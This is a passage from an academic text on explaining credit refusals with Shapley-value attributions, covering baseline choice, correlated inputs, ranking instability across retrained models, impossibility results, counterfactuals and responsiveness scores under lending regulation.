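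The choice of comparison group may not matter much when there are only three factors, because the lender could name all of them. But if there are fifteen and the lender gives no more than the recommended maximum of four reasons, the comparison group can determine which factors the applicant learns about.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. They describe lenders comparing applicants with the general population or with everyone who received credit. Many people in the second group passed easily, so its averages can be far from those of people who only just passed.

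The interpretation does exclude some baselines that would be reasonable elsewhere. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on anything they can't change, such as age. Age then gets an attribution of zero however heavily the model weighs it, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. That might be useful as advice, but a lender may not leave out a principal reason for the refusal, so it couldn't safely choose its reasons this way if age had counted heavily against the applicant.

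Both of the official examples assume that each factor has its own score. A machine-learning model has no such scores, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce something similar. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022), proposes Baseline Shapley with an approved applicant as the reference. In its example, the bank approves anyone with an estimated risk of 25% or less, and the reference is an invented applicant at the 75th percentile of every predictor. For one rejected applicant, the age of the credit record accounted for about 60% of the difference from the reference, and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. These percentages are shares of the distance to an applicant much better than the bank requires, not shares of the refusal.

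*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that lenders should use a reference close to the approval boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and the first official example already uses people who just passed as the reference. Congress also wanted the notices to teach people where they fell short, which is easier to see in a comparison with someone who barely qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the illustration doesn't use one.

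### Would a baseline fixed by law solve the problem?

If the CFPB accepted this argument and required every lender to use the average of applicants who barely passed as the baseline, notices would be comparable and lenders would have less room to pick convenient reasons, as with a shared rule for dividing outputs. Each figure would also come with a stated comparison, which meets the first of our five tests for a number.

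The rule would still settle the matter largely by convention. Measuring mountains from sea level is also a convention, but a harmless one, because any other level would leave them in the same order. Changing the comparison group, however, changes which reason comes first. If the law required a comparison with all applicants instead, length of history would become the official main reason, even though the scorecard and the applicant were the same.

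The approval boundary is better justified as a baseline than a bare convention would be, because the argument for it starts from what a refused applicant wants to know. That argument gives good grounds for rejecting a baseline of zero or the 75th percentile, but it doesn't determine a single baseline. A rule would also have to define "slightly above" the passing score and specify whether to use the average of the group or particular people in it.

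The last choice can reverse the answer again. Suppose half of the people who just passed have 35 points for payment history, 50 for credit use and 0 for length of history, while the other half have 35, 20 and 30. Each group's scores total 85, and the two groups together average 35, 35 and 15, as in the table. Our applicant is 30 points behind the first group on credit use and 10 points ahead on length of history. The applicant is level with the second group on credit use and 20 points behind on length of history. Credit use is the main reason when the applicant is compared with the average, but the applicant is more like the second group, and compared with that group the main reason is length of history.

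Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same kind of reversal in simulated credit records. One rejected applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue debt) and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When Sudjianto and Burakov compared the applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those who had just passed, the delinquency was the main reason for the difference in scores. They then compared the applicant with the 50 people from the same group whom the model treated as most similar. These people had delinquencies closer to the applicant's but used only 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the main reason. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, the Shapley value gives no basis for preferring either comparison.

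## Correlated inputs and retrained models

Even after choosing a comparison population, an analyst has to decide how to draw the missing inputs from it. The decision matters when inputs are correlated. People with high debts, for example, have often used up most of the credit on their cards. To find the value of a coalition that contains only an applicant's debt ratio, the analyst can fill in card use in two ways:

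- The *interventional* way draws card use from the whole population, whatever the applicant's debt ratio. Mixing records, as SHAP software usually does, works like this.
- The *conditional* way draws card use from people with the same debt ratio as the applicant, so the drawn values will mostly be high too.

In symbols, x_S stands for the applicant's values for the inputs in coalition S, and X_R for the remaining inputs:

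interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The two value functions are identical when the inputs are independent.

### Credit for an input the model never reads

Suppose a model's output equals the debt ratio, X₁, and ignores card use, X₂. Both inputs are standard normal (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and their correlation is 0.9. Our applicant has a value of 2 for both. The output is therefore 2 and the average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 2 to divide between the two inputs.

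| Known inputs | None | X₁ | X₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional value | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

The rows differ only where we know card use alone. In that case, the interventional method leaves the estimate of the debt ratio unchanged, while the conditional method sets it to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because someone with such high card use probably has high debts.

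The interventional method attributes 2 to the debt ratio and 0 to card use. Under the conditional method, the debt ratio adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 1.1. Card use adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets an average of 0.9, or 45% of the total, even though the model never reads it.

This doesn't break the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game that the analyst built from the model, and card use adds something in that conditional game. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a similar example in which two inputs always match and the unused one gets half the credit.

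Conditional attributions also depend on which unused inputs the analyst lists. If we leave card use off the list, the debt ratio gets all 2 units. If we list the debt ratio with nine exact copies of itself, its share falls to 10%. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from health data on 25,535 people. A model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When the researchers added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list, it received credit and the other inputs became less important, although the model had not changed.

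### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation because they are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values are the right ones. They distinguish the applicant's real debt ratio from the number entered into the model. Real debts and real card use may affect each other, but changing the number in one field doesn't change the number in another. To find an input's effect on the output, we should therefore change that number and leave the others as they are. This requires knowing only that a model's inputs cause its output, not how debts arise.

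*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) instead treats a coalition's value as the best estimate of the output given only the inputs in that coalition. If those inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with the missing ones, the estimate should take that into account. On this view, assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

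Both groups ran experiments, but each measured error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct attribution as an input's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the interventional value. Aas and colleagues treated the conditional values as the true ones. These experiments can show how accurately software computes each quantity, but not which quantity we should want.

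A more serious objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible cases. Mixing records can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. No such person appeared in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, and the attributions are averages that include that output.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much harm this does. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases all the inputs roughly agreed, and in the other 1% the first five inputs contradicted the rest. They trained a model that detected the odd cases perfectly, then checked whether the five contradictory inputs received the five largest attributions. Interventional attributions failed this test for a quarter of the odd cases when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds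 when it had the most. Conditional attributions failed far less often. The interventional method failed more because it mixes records, which breaks the agreement between inputs and creates new odd cases for the model to detect.

This is better evidence than the earlier experiments because the right answer doesn't come from either formula. But a detector of unusual combinations is close to the worst case for the interventional method. A linear model, by contrast, applies the same weights to an impossible applicant as to a real one, so impossible cases don't distort the attributions. Most credit models fall between the two.

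The conditional version has its own practical weakness, because analysts have to estimate the distribution of card use among people with a given debt ratio, income and job history. Chen and colleagues assumed that all inputs followed a joint normal distribution, while Frye and colleagues trained additional models to estimate it. A poor estimate gives poor attributions, and an applicant would find the estimate hard to check. A software tool's description also doesn't reliably show which version it computes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes TreeSHAP as offering both versions, but Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's attributions roughly followed the interventional ones and did not account properly for correlations.

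Chen and colleagues recommend interventional attributions for explaining a particular model and conditional ones for learning about the world that the data describe.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict default from Lending Club data, then let each applicant reset up to ten inputs to the average, starting with those the attributions ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional attributions. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a model of this type the interventional attribution is how much the prediction changes when an input moves to its average. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the test already reflects a model-centred view, which considers the model apart from the context in which people use it. A real borrower who pays off debts also changes their card use.

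In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave some credit to dropped genes that were correlated with those the model kept. A biologist choosing genes to test next would want this, but a rejected borrower would probably not want to hear about inputs that the model had dropped.

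### Adding causal knowledge

Two further versions use knowledge of what causes what in the applicant's life. Frye, Feige and Rowat's *asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) combine the conditional value function with the restriction discussed earlier, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues proposed *causal Shapley values* in 2020. These keep every order but change the value function to

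v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means setting the facts in S to the applicant's values instead of merely observing them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changing a number in the software. Here the change is to the person's circumstances, so its effects spread to whatever those circumstances influence.

The results for our applicant depend on why debt and card use are correlated:

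| Why X₁ and X₂ are correlated | Asymmetric (X₁, X₂) | Causal (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio affects card use | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Card use affects debt ratio | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Something else, such as job loss, affects both | 1.1 and 0.9 | 2 and 0 |

These versions can capture an input's effect through another input, which the others miss. If heavy card use drove up the debt ratio, then card use contributed to the high output through the debt. But card use gets anything from 0 to 1.8 of the 2 units depending on the row, and we can't tell from the data on X₁ and X₂ which row is true, because all three produce the same correlation. Asymmetric values require at least a partial causal order of the inputs, and causal values also require knowing whether any remaining correlation comes from a shared cause. A bank with 50 inputs is unlikely to know this for all of them.

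### Reasons for a refusal and searches for proxies

Interventional attributions suit a duty to give reasons better than conditional ones do, because Regulation B's commentary limits the reasons to factors that the lender actually scored or considered. A lender that used conditional attributions could tell our applicant that high card use was a principal reason, although the model never read it. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment is a similar reason to prefer interventional attributions, since it also concerns the procedure actually applied. Impossible cases are still a concern if the lender's model is complicated. The lender can partly address this by treating tightly linked inputs as a single player, which keeps those inputs' values together in mixed records.

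Conditional attributions can help detect proxy discrimination. Suppose a lender removes sex from its model's inputs, but the remaining inputs reveal it. The interventional attribution for sex is then zero because the model doesn't take sex as an input, even if it reproduces every difference between men and women in the training data. Conditional attributions can still include sex and show how much of the output someone could have predicted from it. Chen and colleagues suggest this use, but note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

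Frye and colleagues show that the interventional version can badly mislead an auditor. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to penalise reliance on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, yet the overall interventional attribution for sex dropped to zero. A dishonest company could exploit this weakness. The conditional attributions for the two models were similar.

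A large conditional attribution doesn't prove discrimination, however. If a model relies on income, and men in the data earn more, the method will attribute part of the output to sex whether or not the lender has a good reason to use income. A zero attribution doesn't rule out discrimination either. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both methods miss a difference between groups. In lending terms, suppose the model always outputs −1 or 1 for members of one group and −2 or 2 for members of another, with the two outputs equally likely within each group. The average is zero in both groups, so knowing someone's group doesn't change the expected output, and both methods give group membership an attribution of zero. But if the lender refuses everyone above 1.5, it refuses half of the second group and nobody in the first.

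Mougan and colleagues propose examining the attributions for all the other inputs instead. They train a second model to guess a person's group from those attributions, and if it does better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. This catches cases that a comparison of outputs would miss, such as a model that marks one group down on one input and up by the same amount on another. The test is stricter than checking for equal outputs, and whether the law should require it is a separate question.

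### When retraining changes the ranking

Interventional attributions identify the inputs that a particular model relies on. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, which one the model relies on can be an accident of training. Another training run might have produced a model that outputs X₂ instead of X₁. That model would also give our applicant an output of 2, but the interventional attributions would change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2. The conditional attributions would change much less, from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.1, though their order would also reverse.

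Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of inputs. Their rankings are for the whole population, usually by average SHAP value ignoring the sign. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
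- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of inputs, with no ties.

The proof that no ranking can have all three is short:

1. Suppose that two equally acceptable models disagree, so that one gives more credit to income and the other gives more to the debt ratio.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income.
3. A stable ranking has to put income first for the second model too.
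4. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model has to put the debt ratio first, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is unrelated to an impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns attributions for a single model.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They show that it holds when two inputs are interchangeable in the population and the training procedure is random in a way that favours neither. In practice, correlated inputs also need to be similarly important for their rankings to flip. In their test on 32,581 Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, and none of the correlated pairs had an unstable order. The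 paper's subtitle, that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity" (when inputs are strongly correlated), is therefore too broad as a practical warning.

To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which input ranked higher. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) had at least one unstable pair, as did 93% of the datasets with 20 or more inputs.

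Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. If 10% of all possible models would reverse a pair, the survey detects it only 32% of the time, and if 15% would, about 60% of the time. But the survey can also overcount, because it classifies a pair that only 5% of models would reverse as unstable 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. One unstable pair among hundreds may also involve inputs that nobody would report. The survey is good evidence that retraining often reorders some inputs, but it doesn't measure how often retraining reorders the main ones.

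### Averaging and its assumptions

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, typically 25, and averaging their attributions. If a statistical test shows no clear difference between two averages, they are reported as tied. This gives up completeness to gain stability. For the two models in our example, the averages are both 1.

It can take many models to rank correlated inputs stably. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between single models and in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25. The rate reached zero with averages of 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so there was probably only one average and no other to compare it with. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models. Whether two inputs count as tied also depends on the number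 of models, because a larger set can reveal a smaller difference.

The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but other results in the paper require more. The claim that ranking a correlated pair is a coin flip requires the two inputs to be fully interchangeable. The claim that averaging produces exact ties requires a balanced set of models, in which each input dominates equally often, and a constant relationship between attributions and how many times a model's decision trees use an input.

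A formula for gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model, rests on similar assumptions and fits poorly. It predicts that when two inputs have correlation ρ, the dominant one gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other. For a correlation of 0.95 that is about 10 times as much, but in simulations the trees used the dominant input only 1.3 to 2.6 times as often as the other, depending on their depth. Caraker and colleagues offer the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and fit a correction for the simplest trees.

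They also prove that switching to conditional attributions doesn't help when two inputs have equal effects and the same causal position. Our example illustrates why, since the conditional attributions for the two models were still in opposite orders. Their experiment on this point is less useful because, as they acknowledge, the software they used doesn't compute conditional attributions exactly.

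### Does an unstable ranking make a notice wrong?

A lender might train a model with one seed and tell a borrower that the main reason for refusal was insufficient income, when another seed would have made the debt-to-income ratio the main reason. Caraker and colleagues describe such a notice as a coin flip and a compliance risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They recommend naming both inputs as a tied group.

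Their evidence for the coin flip is mixed. In simulated credit data where income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the two changed places only 8% of the time. A second simulation looked at individual applicants, which makes it closer to an actual notice, and its result was more worrying. It included salary, bonus and three other correlated kinds of income, and 43% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different top reason from at least one of 25 models.

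One could reply that a notice explains a refusal by the model the lender actually used. If that model relied on salary, then salary is the reason, and models the lender never deployed are irrelevant. Caraker and colleagues concede that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, and that the instability appears only when someone retrains or compares models.

The reply seems right for Regulation B, and it also counts against the proposed remedy. Suppose the deployed model ignores bonuses but half of the other 24 models use them. The averaged attributions could then put "bonus" on the notice, and the lender would be citing a factor it never scored. Averaging across models has the same effect as conditional attribution within one model, because both spread credit to inputs that could have been used instead. Both methods are useful for learning what predicts default in general, but they aren't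 safe for explaining a single refusal.

Retraining can still make explanations less useful to borrowers. A borrower whose circumstances stay the same could apply in March and again in June, after the lender has retrained its model, and be given a different main reason each time. Both notices could be accurate, but the borrower would learn less from them about what to improve. Auditors also have to examine the deployed model itself, because a copy trained from the same data may rely on different inputs. Two auditors who examine the deployed model in the same way should agree, but if each trains a copy, one might conclude that the lender relies on postcode and the other that it relies on income.

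Caraker and colleagues argue separately that unstable rankings fall under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They note that no regulator has reviewed this reading. It is plausible for a provider that instructs banks to rely on the rankings. But the argument supports only a duty to warn users about instability, not a rule against explaining the deployed model.

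A lender can avoid some of the problem by reporting correlated inputs together. In our example, the debt ratio and card use get a combined 2 units whichever one the model uses, so "high level of borrowing" would remain valid after retraining even though the inputs' separate attributions would change. Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the attributions for groups of dependent inputs. This works when one name naturally covers the inputs, as with salary and bonus. Income and postcode can be correlated too, but a notice that combined them would hide how much postcode contributed, which is what an applicant worried about discrimination wants to know.

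## Whether an attribution tells what would have changed the decision

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what mattered to the refusal and what would reverse it. Attributions may not answer both questions. Even if the missed payment (M) has the largest attribution, an applicant without it might still have been refused.

Take the loan applicant again, with an estimated risk of 62% at a bank that refuses at 40%. The attributions were 22 points for the debt ratio (D), 25 for M and 5 for the short time in the job (T), which are 42%, 48% and 10% of the difference from the reference applicant. To find out what would have changed the decision, we can restore one input at a time to its reference value and run the model again:

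- Without the high debt ratio, the estimate falls to 26% and the bank approves.
- Without the missed payment, it falls to 20% and the bank approves.
- Without the short time in the job, it falls to 50% and the bank still refuses.

The estimate falls by 36, 42 and 12 points. These falls are much larger than the attributions because the Shapley value also averages over combinations of marks that don't apply to this applicant, who has all three.

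We can also calculate Shapley values for the refusal itself, giving each combination of inputs the value 1 if the bank would refuse and 0 if it would approve. Only D and M together, with or without T, reach the 40% cut-off, so D and M each get one half and T gets zero. The short time in the job added 12 points to an estimate already above the cut-off, so it contributed to the score but not to the refusal.

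The cut-off plays no part in the attributions for the score, which stay at 22, 25 and 5 wherever the bank sets it. The contributions to the refusal do depend on it:

| Bank refuses at | Shapley values for the refusal (D, M, T) | Smallest changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | D and M together |
| 25% | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | M alone, or D and T together |
| 40% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | D alone, or M alone |
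| 55% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any one of the three |

With a cut-off of 55%, T is as decisive as M, although its attribution is only a fifth of M's. With a cut-off of 25%, restoring D alone doesn't change the decision, although D's attribution is nearly as large as M's. The rows for 15% and 40% contain the same Shapley values, yet one applicant has to change two things and the other only one. So even if we divide up the decision instead of the score, an applicant still can't tell from the attributions how to reverse the decision.

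### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about this gap for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the total, an axiom also called efficiency. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

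Suppose a model estimates risk from the debt ratio alone. It estimates a 10% risk at the baseline ratio of 20%, and a 40% risk for an applicant whose ratio is 50%. Any complete attribution method must assign all 30 percentage points of the difference to the debt ratio, whether the risk rises steadily between those ratios or peaks at 45% for a ratio of 40% and then gradually falls. In the second case, paying off a little debt would raise the applicant's estimated risk. The attribution measures how far the output is from its baseline value, but the applicant needs to know which way the output would move from where they are now.

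The theorem concerns someone who wants to tell two such behaviours apart, sees only the attribution, and may use any rule to choose between them. For each behaviour, take the rule's success rate on the least favourable model that behaves that way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

worst-case success if the output is rising + worst-case success if it is falling ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0. Both total 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" refers to. The phrase describes what the attribution can guarantee, and it doesn't imply that attributions point the wrong way half the time for the models lenders train. To study the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues drew models at random from a simple family of one-input curves and proved that, for suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50%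 of the time. In their experiments on real datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients also performed close to random guessing.

The theorem assumes, first, that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and second, that the class of possible models includes some that behave in the chosen way near the applicant and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods do identify the right behaviour for them. Models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, don't meet the second assumption as written because their output changes in steps, though two such models could disagree in the same way as the two curves above.

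If the baseline is a single case, the first assumption also means the theorem doesn't cover the useful question of what happens when an input moves all the way to its baseline value. The attribution gives that result exactly for a model that only adds up its inputs' effects, but not for our loan model, which has interactions.

The theorem does cover whether raising or lowering an input would help and whether the output responds to the input at all, and people rely on attributions to judge both. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

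They propose running the model again with different inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A lender can easily do that many runs. The theorem matters most for applicants, because they have no access to the model and see only what the lender puts in the notice.

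### Irrelevant inputs at the top of the list

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) and several companion papers criticize the Shapley value on logical grounds. Their objection relies on the notion of relevance mentioned earlier, under which an input is *irrelevant* if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the result.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* gives an example with four yes/no inputs. The model flags a case if the first input is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes". When all four inputs are "no", the model doesn't flag the case, and changing the first input wouldn't alter that, so the first input is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12. The first input's value is positive because a "no" there, when we know nothing else, doubles the chance of a flag from 3/16 to 3/8.

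One could object that the two inputs have different signs. The first pushed towards a flag, but no flag was raised, so a notice listing only what pushed towards the actual result would omit it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this objection because the first input plays no role in producing the result or in changing it. But their own counts suggest that the sign matters a good deal. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs, and in 62% of them an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. The rate is 10% when counting cases instead of functions, and it drops to 1.1% when the two inputs must also have the same sign. Most of these functions are also very different from a credit model.

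More realistic evidence comes from two published decision trees, one that classifies patients by their symptoms and one that judges whether fruit is ripe. Huang and Marques-Silva found that, ignoring the signs of the scores, an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one in 19.7% of cases for the first tree and 16.8% for the second. These percentages cover all possible combinations of inputs, weighted equally, so a bizarre set of symptoms counts as much as a typical one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes/no inputs, so it isn't confined to small models.

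Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that relevance is a different quantity from the one Shapley values measure. They point out that an input belongs to some minimal set of changes that reverses the result if and only if it is relevant, so someone who wants a different decision never needs to change an irrelevant input. This seems to me a decisive objection to using Shapley values of the score to advise an applicant. It is a much weaker objection to using them to divide the score among the inputs, because the first input did shift the expected output.

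### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the problem to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. In a lending version of their main example, a model gives 150 points to anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, it gives 200 points to people with savings and none to people without. An applicant who has both gets 150 points, and the guarantor alone determines that score. But if all four combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for the guarantor and 25 for the savings. Learning that the applicant has a guarantor raises the expected score by 25 points if we don't know about the savings and lowers it by 25 if we do, so the two effects cancel out.

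Their replacement gives a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the result and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantor then scores 1 and the savings score 0. More generally, an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. These scores are the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power, and our refusal game works the same way.

This fixes the ranking of irrelevant inputs, but whether some inputs guarantee a decision depends on which values the others may take. The refusal game allowed only two values for each input. Suppose that 40 years in the same job would bring the estimate below 40% even for someone with this applicant's debts and missed payment. If we allow that value, D and M no longer guarantee a refusal, and D, M and T get one third each. The attribution therefore depends on the range the analyst chooses, much as it depends on the baseline.

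Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores are the same whether we compute them from the sets that guarantee the result or from the sets whose change could overturn it. This explains why the rows for 15% and 40% match in the table of cut-offs. It also means we can't use the corrected scores to tell an applicant who needs one change from one who needs two.

The corrected scores can also be much harder to compute. To approximate them with less computation, Létoffé and colleagues replace the model's output with a yes or no for whether it matches the applicant's result, then run SHAP as usual. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases. The modified version did so in none of them, though Létoffé and colleagues don't guarantee that it never will.

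### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

The sets contain information that the scores leave out. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision. For our applicant, this set is D and M, as long as each input can take only the two values in the game. With a cut-off of 25%, there would be two sufficient reasons, M with D and M with T.

According to *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), software can find a sufficient reason quickly for a single decision tree, and usually in reasonable time for models that combine many trees. Finding one for a neural network remains too hard in practice. A sufficient reason can also be long, since it may have to fix dozens of inputs to guarantee the decision for every possible value of the others.

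A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case that would have got a different decision. The usual method looks for the closest one:

x* = the x̃ that minimises d(x, x̃), among cases where the decision for x̃ differs from the decision for x

Here x is the applicant and d measures distance. Every sufficient reason contains at least one input from each minimal set of inputs whose change would reverse the decision. Otherwise, the decision could be reversed without changing any input in the sufficient reason, so those inputs would not guarantee it.

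Choosing which counterfactuals to report is hard when there are many. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that distance is a poor measure of how hard a change is for a person. Whether €3,000 less debt is "closer" than two more years in a job depends on how the analyst scales euros and years. The closest case is also not clearly the best one to report when another is only slightly further away and the data are noisy. But listing dozens would leave the applicant with no idea where to start.

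Watson proposes selecting the counterfactual cases that matter to the person asking, then summarising them with Shapley values. But the summary is an average, so the applicant still can't tell which change would be enough to alter the decision.

Some counterfactuals are true but useless as advice. Our applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, but can't now make that payment on time. Knowing this still helps if the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, because the applicant can then get the record corrected.

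### Inputs the applicant can change

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, start from what a person can actually change. An input's *responsiveness score* is the proportion of possible changes to that input that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = P( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes the person could make to input j, including knock-on effects, such as building up a longer account history while getting older. In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0.

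Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets. For each refused applicant, they listed the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, as a lender might in a notice, and checked whether changing any one of them could bring approval. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model:

| Dataset | Refused applicants who could get approval by changing one input | SHAP's list included such an input | LIME's list included such an input |
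|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

In the home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists contained no input that, changed alone, would have led to approval. Much of this is due to the model, because 36.8% of refused applicants needed to change several inputs at once and 22.2% could not get approved at all. For the remaining 41%, a single change was enough, and SHAP's lists included such a change for just over half of them. The German result is harder to blame on the model. Only 9 of the 36 inputs there can change, and SHAP's lists never included a useful one. Leaving out the unchangeable inputs raised the share of lists with a useful input from zero to 34.9%.

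Lists based on responsiveness scores contain only useful inputs by definition, not as an experimental finding. The scores also depend on which changes count as possible. Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are indisputably impossible, such as getting younger, and counted the rest equally. A high score for income therefore means that many higher or lower incomes would change the decision, not that the applicant has any prospect of earning them.

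An applicant who knows which input could change the decision can still be misled if they don't know how far to change it, or in which direction. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another had a monthly income of $4,100 and, if only their income changed, would have been approved only by earning at least $581 less. A lender that finds such cases has good reason to fix the model before improving the notice.

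### What the bank could tell our applicant

Suppose the applicant can reduce their debts but can't undo the missed payment, and that a longer time in the job would not be enough by itself. Each method supports a different true statement:

| Method | A true statement | What the applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "The missed payment accounts for 25 of the 52 points between your estimated risk and our reference applicant's." | Whether any change would have led to approval |
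| Sufficient reason | "Your debt ratio and missed payment were enough for a refusal, whatever your time in the job." | How much lower the debt ratio would have to be |
| Counterfactual | "With our reference applicant's debt ratio and no other change, we would have approved the loan." | What else would have worked, and whether the bank will use the same model next time |
| Responsiveness score | "Of these three factors, only your debt ratio could get you an approval if you changed it." | That the missed payment also mattered |

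An American bank could not use the last statement on its own, because it omits the missed payment, a principal reason for the refusal. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who have no way to get approved and alerting developers or regulators instead, but those people have the same right to reasons as everyone else. Responsiveness scores would work better as an addition to the list of reasons.

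The counterfactual leaves the bank more freedom to choose which reason it gives. Lowering the debt ratio alone would have reversed the refusal, and so would removing the missed payment, so the bank could truthfully mention either one and leave out the other.

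## How the explaining party can shape the numbers

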